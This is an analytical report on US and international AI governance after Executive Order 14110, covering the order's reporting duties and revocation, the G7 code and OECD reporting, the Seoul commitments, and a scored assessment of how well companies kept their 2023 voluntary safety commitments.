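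Part of this argument does not apply to section 4.2. Mehra quoted the order's aims of reducing fraud and discrimination and labelling AI-made content to show that it strayed from national defence, but those passages come from the general statements of purpose and policy at the start of the order. The interim tests in section 4.2 concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, among other things, and do not cover bias. The point about supply is also weaker than it looks, because the clause on industry studies covers the "capabilities" of American industry and does not require a shortage.

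Mehra's suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. Industry surveys normally cover what companies can make, whereas section 4.2 required continuing reports on whether particular products were dangerous, which is what a regulator would want to know. But Mehra conceded that the information clause is broad, and thought courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, much of the dispute is about how Biden justified the reports, and a differently worded order might have required many of the same ones.

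The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned of a "backdoor licensing regime" and urged Congress to narrow the act. Under the order, a company that had filed its report did not need a licence to train or release a model. The worry had some basis, though, because another section required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate or oversee models that could help people make weapons, including through mandatory safety evaluations. The group also doubted that AI mattered to national defence, noting that a prize for matching a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, which weakened this part of the argument.

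The government's defenders stressed how little the order had demanded. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the reports as continuing the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth probably meant the compulsory powers in Title I. He called Biden's use of the act "far more modest" than that, and noted that Republicans had attacked even Biden's use as overreach.

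No court ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked the order. The information clause is broad enough to give the government a good case for surveying the few companies building the largest models. The government's case for permanent safety reporting was less certain.

### From survey to revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" their safety test results and other vital information with the Department of Commerce.

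The September notice confirms that the bureau collected information through the survey, but it doesn't name the companies or include their answers, so nobody outside government can use the survey to judge whether a particular signatory had tested its models well or guarded its weights. The act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

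The bureau intended to replace this single survey with a permanent system. Under the rule it proposed in September 2024, a company would have to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After its last such activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

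For example, a company planning a large training run for August would have to notify the bureau by 15 April. Officials could then ask about its security months before there were any weights to steal. Under the July commitments, outsiders might first have learned of the model from the safety report published at its release.

The proposal was also somewhat broader than the order. Section 4.2 listed three subjects for developers' reports, and the bureau added a fourth, other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. It dropped the condition that a reportable cluster be in a single data centre, but raised the networking speed threshold for reporting from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left models trained on biological data for a separate survey. The bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, a small burden for companies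 that could afford such training runs. The proposal still did not require models to pass any test.

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's order and many others, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the temporary thresholds and the instruction to Commerce to require reports from developers and cluster owners, and the quarterly reports never began. Agencies no longer had to finish their remaining tasks under the order, such as the final stage of the work on labelling government content.

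Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything officials did under it. Another order that month told presidential advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order, which would have been unnecessary if they had all lapsed (Federal Register, 2025). For example, in July 2024 NIST had published the companion to its AI Risk Management Framework that Biden's order called for, with advice on managing the risks of generative AI. Companies could still use this guidance after the revocation, but it had always been voluntary.

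The Defense Production Act also remained in force, as did Commerce's authority to conduct surveys under it, which came from an earlier order that Trump did not revoke. The instruction to keep surveying AI companies ended in January 2025, but the new administration could have sent them another mandatory survey without reviving Biden's order.

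## The G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Group of Seven (G7) published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Eight of the code's eleven actions match the eight promises that companies had made in Washington in July, often in the same words.

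The G7's work on AI began before the July commitments. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in response to the rapid spread of generative models (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). In July the White House announced that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7's digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September, and the leaders then welcomed the finished code and a set of guiding principles.

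In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments call on organizations to act, mostly using the word "should", whereas the July text contains commitments by the companies themselves. No company had to sign the code. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" and has no scope clause comparing new models with GPT-4 or any other benchmark.

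It would therefore have been hard to argue that the code, like the July clause, left out Inflection-2. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* listed the eleven actions and supported all of them three weeks before the company announced Inflection-2.

### Eleven actions and eight promises

| G7 action | Closest July promise | How the wording compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Red-teaming | Near-identical list of subjects, widened |
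| 2. Deal with flaws and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders | Near-identical on bounties, but weaker; monitoring of incidents is new |
| 3. Report publicly on abilities and limits | Public reporting | Near-identical, with human rights added |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing | Widened to incidents and to reports for the public |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk-management policies | None of its own | Mostly new |
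| 6. Invest in security controls | Protecting weights | Near-identical on insider threats, widened to algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Marking audio and images | Near-identical on identifiers, widened to all content |
| 8. Research ways to reduce risks | Research on harms to society | Widened to safety and security |
| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | Society's great problems | Near-identical, with global health and education among the examples |
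| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | None of its own | Expands passages in two July promises |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage data quality | None of its own | Mostly new |

The July commitments cover parts of the fifth and tenth actions. Companies had promised to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures, but not to adopt a policy assigning responsibility for risks or to train staff in it. They had also promised to develop shared safety standards through a forum, and to work with standards bodies on ways to tell AI-made audio and images from human-made ones. The G7 extended the work on standards to testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting.

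The eleventh action departs further from the July text, in which "intellectual property" means the companies' own, such as their model weights. The G7 also asked developers to respect other people's intellectual property, including copyrighted material, and to manage the quality of their training data. It did not ask them to disclose what they trained on, the same omission that Gary Marcus had criticized in July.

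The G7 kept the July red-teaming clauses on weapons, hacking and self-replication almost word for word. It added further risks to test for: nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". Under the code, developers should test at several points in a system's life, particularly before release, and use the results to reduce the risks they find.

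Under the code, organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This principle bears on how a developer should respond to bad test results, and the July text has no equivalent. But the G7 never defined "substantial", so a developer that finds its model gives some help with a biological weapon still has to decide for itself whether the risk is substantial.

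The sixth action covers the security of model weights. The G7 copied the July standard for insider threat programmes, including its weakness, which is that it still judges a company's programme by how well the company guards its other secrets. The G7 added regular reviews of security measures, an assessment of cybersecurity risks and a process for managing vulnerabilities. It also dropped the word "unreleased" from the sentence on storing weights securely. That sentence probably does not restrict a company like Meta that publishes weights on purpose, since one of its aims is to prevent "unsanctioned release".

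The bounty promise became weaker in the G7 code, where the second action says developers are only "encouraged to consider" bounties, contests or prizes. The G7 did ask that channels for reporting flaws be open to a diverse set of people, including ordinary users, but it offered researchers no safe harbour.

The code's seventh action, on marking AI-generated "content", covers every kind of content, including text, which the July promise left out. It also drops the July exemption for systems introduced before a company has developed its watermark. However, developers need to mark content only "where technically feasible", and a company could argue that reliable watermarks for text are not yet feasible. The G7 also encouraged labels or disclaimers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which a customer-service chatbot could display without watermarking its text.

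### How much came from Washington

Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said in a CSIS interview in December 2024 that the code was "built heavily" on the companies' promises. He was in a good position to know, but he was also defending the record of an administration with 42 days left in office. He described the international work as American leadership, in which the United States took "the input from our industry" and made it the basis of an agreement. He may therefore have overstated his own country's part.

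The wording supports him, though. Besides the shared lists and phrases, the code's first action mistakenly refers to "organizations making these commitments", although the code is a set of requests from governments. The phrase "companies making this commitment" appears under all eight July promises, and someone seems to have copied it into the code and changed little more than the noun. The July text had been public for three months by then, so the G7 almost certainly borrowed from Washington rather than the other way around.

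Japan and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, also shaped the code. Buchanan credited a "close partnership with the Japanese government", and Inflection AI credited Japan's presidency with a wide-ranging review of what commitments the world needed. The code explicitly builds on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, which already called for developers to keep track of datasets, processes and decisions. The code's first action repeats this in similar words.

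Europe's influence is harder to document. The code refers to a system's "placement on the market", a standard term in European Union product law, and repeatedly to a "risk-based approach", which was also the basis of the EU's draft AI law. The July text contains neither phrase and does not mention human rights, which appear throughout the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* presents the wider package of principles and code as a way to safeguard individual rights.

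Buchanan's "heavily" therefore seems fair. The July commitments supplied most of the code's practical measures, while the language of rights, the attention to data and much of the risk management probably came from elsewhere. The code follows the commitments more closely than Executive Order 14110 does. OpenAI first had the risk of self-replication tested in GPT-4, and by October seven governments wanted advanced developers everywhere to examine it.

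### From a code to a questionnaire

The White House had created no way to monitor the July promises. In the code, the G7 governments committed to developing monitoring tools with the OECD and others. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the group asked the OECD to design a monitoring system in line with a ministerial declaration made in Trento that March, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Twenty organizations in ten countries tested the system between July and September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025.

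Organizations take part by answering a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes in full. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Those in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* cover all four of the main July promises:

- how the organization tests a system, for example by red-teaming, before it leaves development, and whether it uses independent experts
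- how it limits access to unreleased model weights, and whether it has an insider threat programme
- whether it has incentives for people to report risks and vulnerabilities responsibly
- whether it uses watermarks, labels or other means of identifying AI-generated content

The questionnaire also asks where training data came from. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company's system cards describe the sources at a high level, to balance disclosure with protecting trade secrets.

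Organizations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not verify the answers themselves. The OECD may remove an organization from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but someone other than these officials would have to find the discrepancy.

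### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Six of the sixteen signatories filed in the first round: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. In the second round, Cohere filed for the first time, and Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed again. Google probably did too, because the list has an unnamed American entry for that round and another on the date of Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

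Amazon is the exception among the returning companies. It was one of more than fifty organizations that pledged to report under a new version of the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026), but its only listed report dates from 31 October 2025. The OECD's rules call for a new report at least every twelve months, so Amazon was a month late by the end of November 2026.

Nine signatories have never filed a report: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues gave these nine, and only two other companies, Cohere and Salesforce, zero for public evidence on weight security. The nine broke no promise by not filing, since the 2023 signatories did not agree to answer a G7 questionnaire. But the reporting system has therefore produced nothing new about the signatories with the least information on the public record.

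### What the answers are worth

OpenAI's 2025 answer on model weights shows what a report can add to the July promise. OpenAI says it treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", gives access only to people whose roles require it, and has a "robust insider threat detection program". This largely restates the promise as current practice, but the July text did not require OpenAI to say publicly that the programme existed. OpenAI also gave details that the promise lacks, including a dedicated insider threat team and an independent security audit at least once a year.

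The answer is still OpenAI's own account. Wang and colleagues accepted companies' published statements as evidence, so a company that had scored zero might raise its score by publishing a similar answer, without changing its security.

Other answers give less detail. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the reply to the question on testing refers readers to a section of the company's website headed "Voluntary Commitments". The heading suggests that Anthropic sees the G7 code and its earlier promises as overlapping. If the company later edits that section, readers won't be able to tell from the report what the answer was in April 2025.

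Bogen and colleagues found this habit widespread when they read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies under close public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less and pointed to documents they controlled. Most organizations did not clearly separate existing measures from planned or trial ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help readers judge whether the programmes worked. Thirteen reports covered the whole company and ten mixed company policy with particular models, so even honest reports may be hard to compare.

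The researchers partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organization does something but not how. A company with a hundred people watching for insider threats and a company with one can both answer yes.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* was more favourable about the first twenty reports, which it said gave an unprecedented insight into the industry's inner workings. But it also found that the use of watermarks and other technical ways to trace content remained limited, and that larger firms were mostly piloting them. That finding deserves more weight than the reports' general assurances, because companies had no obvious reason to understate what they were doing.

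Participants strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalize honesty. The objection is fair as long as nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted having no insider threat programme would rank below one that exaggerated a weak programme. Verifying the answers would solve this, and Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies at least disclose which parts of their reports an outsider had audited.

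The reports also cannot show why a company adopted a practice. According to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), many of the first-round filers emphasized European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that marks its images may be doing so to keep its July promise, follow the G7 code, prepare for European law or serve its customers, and its answer could be the same in each case.

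### After the American order ended

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 had no legal effect on the code, which does not depend on American law. The OECD opened the reporting system eighteen days later. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen developers had pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All six of these American companies filed reports within the year. The reports were public, and in that respect they improved on the confidential reports required by the order.

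The system then grew, mostly outside the United States. In May 2026, under the French presidency, the OECD launched version 2.0, which distinguishes model developers from companies that build or use applications and takes account of AI agents. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft contributed to the task force behind it. Ten of the 35 reports filed in 2026 came from France, which had none in the first round, while the number from American organizations stayed at seven. Many of the newcomers are small firms that use AI or advise on it. Their reports may be useful to customers but contain little about how anyone tests or secures a frontier model.

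### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, after the code was published but before its reporting system began, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. These promises returned to the form of the July text. Nine of the companies had also signed in Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and Elon Musk's xAI.

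The Seoul text opens by listing all eight July promises as good practices, in much the same words. Companies again agree to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The promise to mark AI-generated content again covers only audio and visual material, not the wider range in the G7 code, so the drafters probably worked directly from the July wording.

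The main addition covers what a company does with its test results. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy it. This is close to the pause that experts favoured in the GovAI survey and that the July text left out.

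OpenAI's 2025 report to the OECD gives an example of such thresholds. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and before it further develops a model that reaches "Critical". If tests put a half-trained model at "Critical" for cyberattacks, for example, OpenAI would need those safeguards before it continued training.

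Again, some companies were already doing this. Anthropic published a policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI did so that December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first such frameworks in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, so the promise probably changed what some signatories disclosed. The companies still choose their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. A company can keep the Seoul promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach, although anyone who reads the published framework can now object to the threshold.

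## Where the signatories stood when the order was revoked

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the July signatories had had eighteen months to act on their promises, the September group sixteen, and Apple six. The fullest account of their progress is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies on documents published by 31 December 2024. They found public evidence for a little over half of what the average company had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

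### How the researchers scored the promises

The researchers based each of their thirty yes-or-no indicators on a phrase in the text. For example, they turned the promise on harms to society into four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and protect children?

For evidence, they read the companies' own blog posts, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks, and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find more. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each score depended only on what the company itself had published. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they did not or if the search found nothing.

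The two scorers gave a source and a quotation for every answer, and the whole team discussed and settled the 117 answers on which they disagreed. The paper calls their 75.6% agreement rate "substantial", which is generous, because two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would also agree fairly often. If both scorers said yes about as often as the final table does (53% of the time), chance alone would make them agree on about half the questions. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

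κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little at that level of agreement, but its 21-point lead over Apple is far too large to be the result of scoring error.

| Company | Joined | In the Frontier Model Forum | Points out of 30 | Score |
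|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
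| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% |

These points come from the study's table of individual judgements, which adds up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%. The body of both versions of the study also gives 53.3%, but the abstract of the full version gives 52%, the abstract of Wang and colleagues' shorter conference version gives 54%, and the company scores listed in the prose average 52.5%. The study's averages for groups of companies match the table, so 53.3% is the figure to use.

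The whole discrepancy comes from Palantir and Scale AI, which score 11 points each in the prose but 14 and 12 in the table. Palantir's three extra points are all for protecting model weights, for which it gets full marks in the table and zero in the prose. This error also explains why the paper has two averages for that promise, 17% and 22.9%.

The weighting affects the average more than this mistake does. Public reporting has seven indicators and bounties only two, so publishing good model cards raises a company's score more than paying for reports of flaws. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the average drops to 49%.

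### The Frontier Model Forum

The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories. Four of the six had founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Some of those points came from membership itself. The promise on sharing information had four indicators, and the researchers gave members credit for two of them (sharing with other companies, and belonging to a forum that shares information on risks) largely because they were members. Amazon, for instance, got its point for sharing with other companies because it belongs to the Forum, which exists partly for that purpose, so the point doesn't show that Amazon warned anyone of a risk. But without those two indicators the gap only narrows from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so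 membership credit explains little of it.

Early signatories also scored higher, with the July group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains this, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, and suggest that the promises suited the July companies' businesses better. The gap between the July and September groups is largely the same as the gap between Forum members and other companies, because the July group consists of the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection signed early, did not join the Forum, and scored 36.7%, which is below the September average. This suggests that signing early made little difference, though one company is weak evidence. A more likely explanation is that the other six were large developers of frontier models with staff to test and document them, while several of the September companies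 mainly built on or supplied other firms' models.

The other half of the information-sharing promise was to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no sign that members shared non-public information with the government through it. A zero here is especially hard to interpret, because a company could have reported its test results in the Commerce Department's confidential survey of January 2024 and still not earned the point.

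The companies did little better on the promises that attracted the least attention in 2023. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for an AI system, but the researchers judged that this had not taught the public anything about the technology.

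### What a point is worth

Companies got no credit for work they had not adequately documented in public. OpenAI got zero for an insider threat programme because it had not published enough to show that it had one, though in 2025 it told the OECD that it did. Adobe had described testing Firefly, its image generator, but got zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks the tests covered. The researchers did not find that either company had broken its commitments, and they acknowledge that secrecy about security can be reasonable.

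The researchers were also lenient in giving companies a point for a single constructive step, even when the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety organization, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they deducted nothing for it.

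Half the companies also received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, although they produced none. The researchers reasoned that a company with nothing to mark had not broken the commitment. That is fair to the companies, but it inflates the average, which falls to exactly 50% without those 32 judgements.

The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. Adobe earned a point for working with its industry on ways to identify AI-made content because of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition it had founded in 2019. Adobe was keeping its promise, but it would presumably have run the coalition anyway. The researchers recognized this problem and recommended that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders could see what the companies had changed.

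Some of the zeros may concern promises the company had not made. The researchers chose flagship models because the scope clauses refer to leading models, but a flagship can fall outside its company's clause. On the moving reading of the July clause, for example, the five model-specific promises did not apply to a flagship that was less powerful than a rival's.

The study's main limitation is that its evidence stops twenty days before the revocation, so its scores don't show whether a company later cut or expanded its safety testing. It is still useful as a baseline, because someone could apply the same thirty questions to the companies' later documents. Even then, a higher score might only mean that European law or the OECD's questionnaire had made a company publish more.

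### What reporters found in 2024

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories about their commitments, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

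Most of that agrees with the later scores. The exception is public reporting, for which the six companies that replied earned 81% of the available points. Several of those points were easy to earn. For instance, all sixteen signatories described their models' capabilities, which companies have a strong commercial reason to do.

The experts the magazine consulted were not impressed. *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), a University of Michigan news item, quotes Merve Hickok, a lecturer there, who saw some good practices in companies' own products but thought the companies were "nowhere near" where they should be on governance and the protection of rights. CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation* quotes Brandie Nonnecke making much the same complaint as in 2023, that companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Wang and colleagues partly addressed this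 complaint by writing the questions themselves, but the companies still supplied all the evidence.

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check by the AI news site Transformer, came closer to identifying a breach. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told the site that most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, though often weakly. But Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five subjects in the red-teaming promise. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for this specifically, but said it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

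Meta's answer is better evidence of a breach than a zero in a score table, because the company itself described what it had left out. But it does not prove a breach. Proof would require showing that the scope clause covered the models in question and that the cyber tests did not amount to "significant attention" to self-replication.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, completing it in a week. Wang and colleagues, who excluded press reports, gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Their rule kept unproven allegations out of the scores, but also meant that only a company's own publications could count against it.

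By November 2024 the companies had more to report. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, collected updates from six of the original seven. Amazon, for example, had helped host a workshop on how AI might contribute to biological threats. Inflection again gave no details, though its chief executive, Sean White, said it was still working on red-teaming and safety evaluation before release.

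That September, Ben Buchanan of the Biden administration had said that companies "have lived up to" their promise to publish model cards showing the tests they had run, but this was too generous to the signatories as a whole. Wang and colleagues found published safety evaluations from only five of the sixteen, though all five were among the original seven.

Miller noticed that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit". The companies had not promised audits, so they had not broken a commitment, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts, which former insiders advised against. David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams until 2023, told a Senate committee that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth" and that those teams no longer existed. If the teams are gone, that bears directly on the promise to empower trust and safety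 teams, for which Meta scored zero.

EPIC, the privacy group that had called for enforceable rules in 2023, also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI's data scraping, its testing, and its failure to say enough about the reports it owed under Executive Order 14110. The last point was weak because those reports were confidential, so OpenAI's silence could not show that it had failed to file them.

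### Whether the promises outlived the order

Revoking the order did not cancel the commitments. The first seven companies had made them three months before Biden signed the order, which neither extended nor replaced them. Wang and colleagues also observe that the commitments "were not undone". But the officials who had obtained them left office at the same time. Biden's White House had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and it could no longer do so once the administration ended.

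Whether the promises still stand depends on the duration clause in the White House's text, which states that the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Executive Order 14110 probably did not meet this condition. It required developers only to report on their red-teaming and the security of their weights, whereas the promises required them to act on these subjects. Apple also signed in July 2024, while the reporting duty was in force, and the White House publicly welcomed it. Neither would have bothered if they thought the promises had expired. If the order had met the condition, the promises might have lapsed in early 2024, and revoking the order would not obviously have revived them.

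The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. Every provider must document its model, help businesses that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must test them, including adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches.

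California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition would cover a model that helped someone build a biological weapon but not one that treated job applicants unfairly, although the July red-teaming promise also included bias.

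| July 2023 promise | EU duties for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Test models with systemic risk and reduce the risks | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks |
| Share information on risks | Report serious incidents to regulators | Report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Protect unreleased weights | Adequate security for models with systemic risk | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights |
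| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None | None, though the public can report incidents to the state |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | None here; another part of the Act covers marking | None |
| Publish reports on new models | Documents for regulators and customers, and a public summary of training data | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Research harms to society | None | None |
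| Address society's great problems | None | None |

New York's RAISE Act can't have ended the promises yet, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, SB 53. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Like SB 53, it does not require anyone to pay for reports of flaws or to mark AI-made images.

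None of these laws covers "substantially the same issues" as the eight promises taken together. The duration clause refers to "these voluntary commitments" as a set, which suggests that they were meant to end together. On that reading, all eight are still in effect.

A company could instead apply the clause to each promise separately. It could then reasonably argue that European law has replaced its promises to test models and protect weights, at least for models it sells in Europe. The argument based on California's SB 53 is a little weaker, because that law mostly lets a company decide what its framework says and then requires the company to follow it. The promises on bounties and on research into social harms would remain under either argument.

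Stability AI is best known for image generators, which take far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so SB 53 probably does not apply to it. If SB 53 requires nothing of the company, it would be odd for that law to have released the company from its promises.

The context suggests that the clause means federal regulations. According to the July text, the promises were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and Biden's officials were seeking new legislation from Congress at the time. If so, the condition is even further from being met, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.

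The promises were probably still in effect at the end of 2026. They may give little assurance, since the companies said only that they "intend" the promises to last, and they could change their minds without any new law.

### Anthropic's missing pledges

Anthropic almost appeared to have changed its mind about the commitments. In late 2024 it published a web page listing all its voluntary commitments and the steps it had taken to meet them, which Wang and colleagues singled out as an example for other companies. By early March 2025 the page no longer listed the 2023 commitments.

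The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, spotted the change and publicized it on X, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic had also renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub". Its pledges on AI-generated sexual abuse images, which also dated from the Biden years, were still there.

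Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the removal was unintentional and not "a change in substance", and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." None of the eight promises required a company to keep a list on its website, so the deletion did not break any of them. Clark's reply may matter more than the deletion, because a regulator that wanted to treat a broken promise as deception could now rely on a public statement made after the revocation, as well as the one from 2023.

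Anthropic restored the pledges, but only in part. The version of its hub dated 28 August 2025 includes the 2023 commitments as the fourth of eight sets. Under most of the practices it describes, the hub lists related commitments, such as the G7 code or the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't list the 2023 commitments under any of them. The hub therefore doesn't show which practices were meant to fulfil the 2023 commitments.

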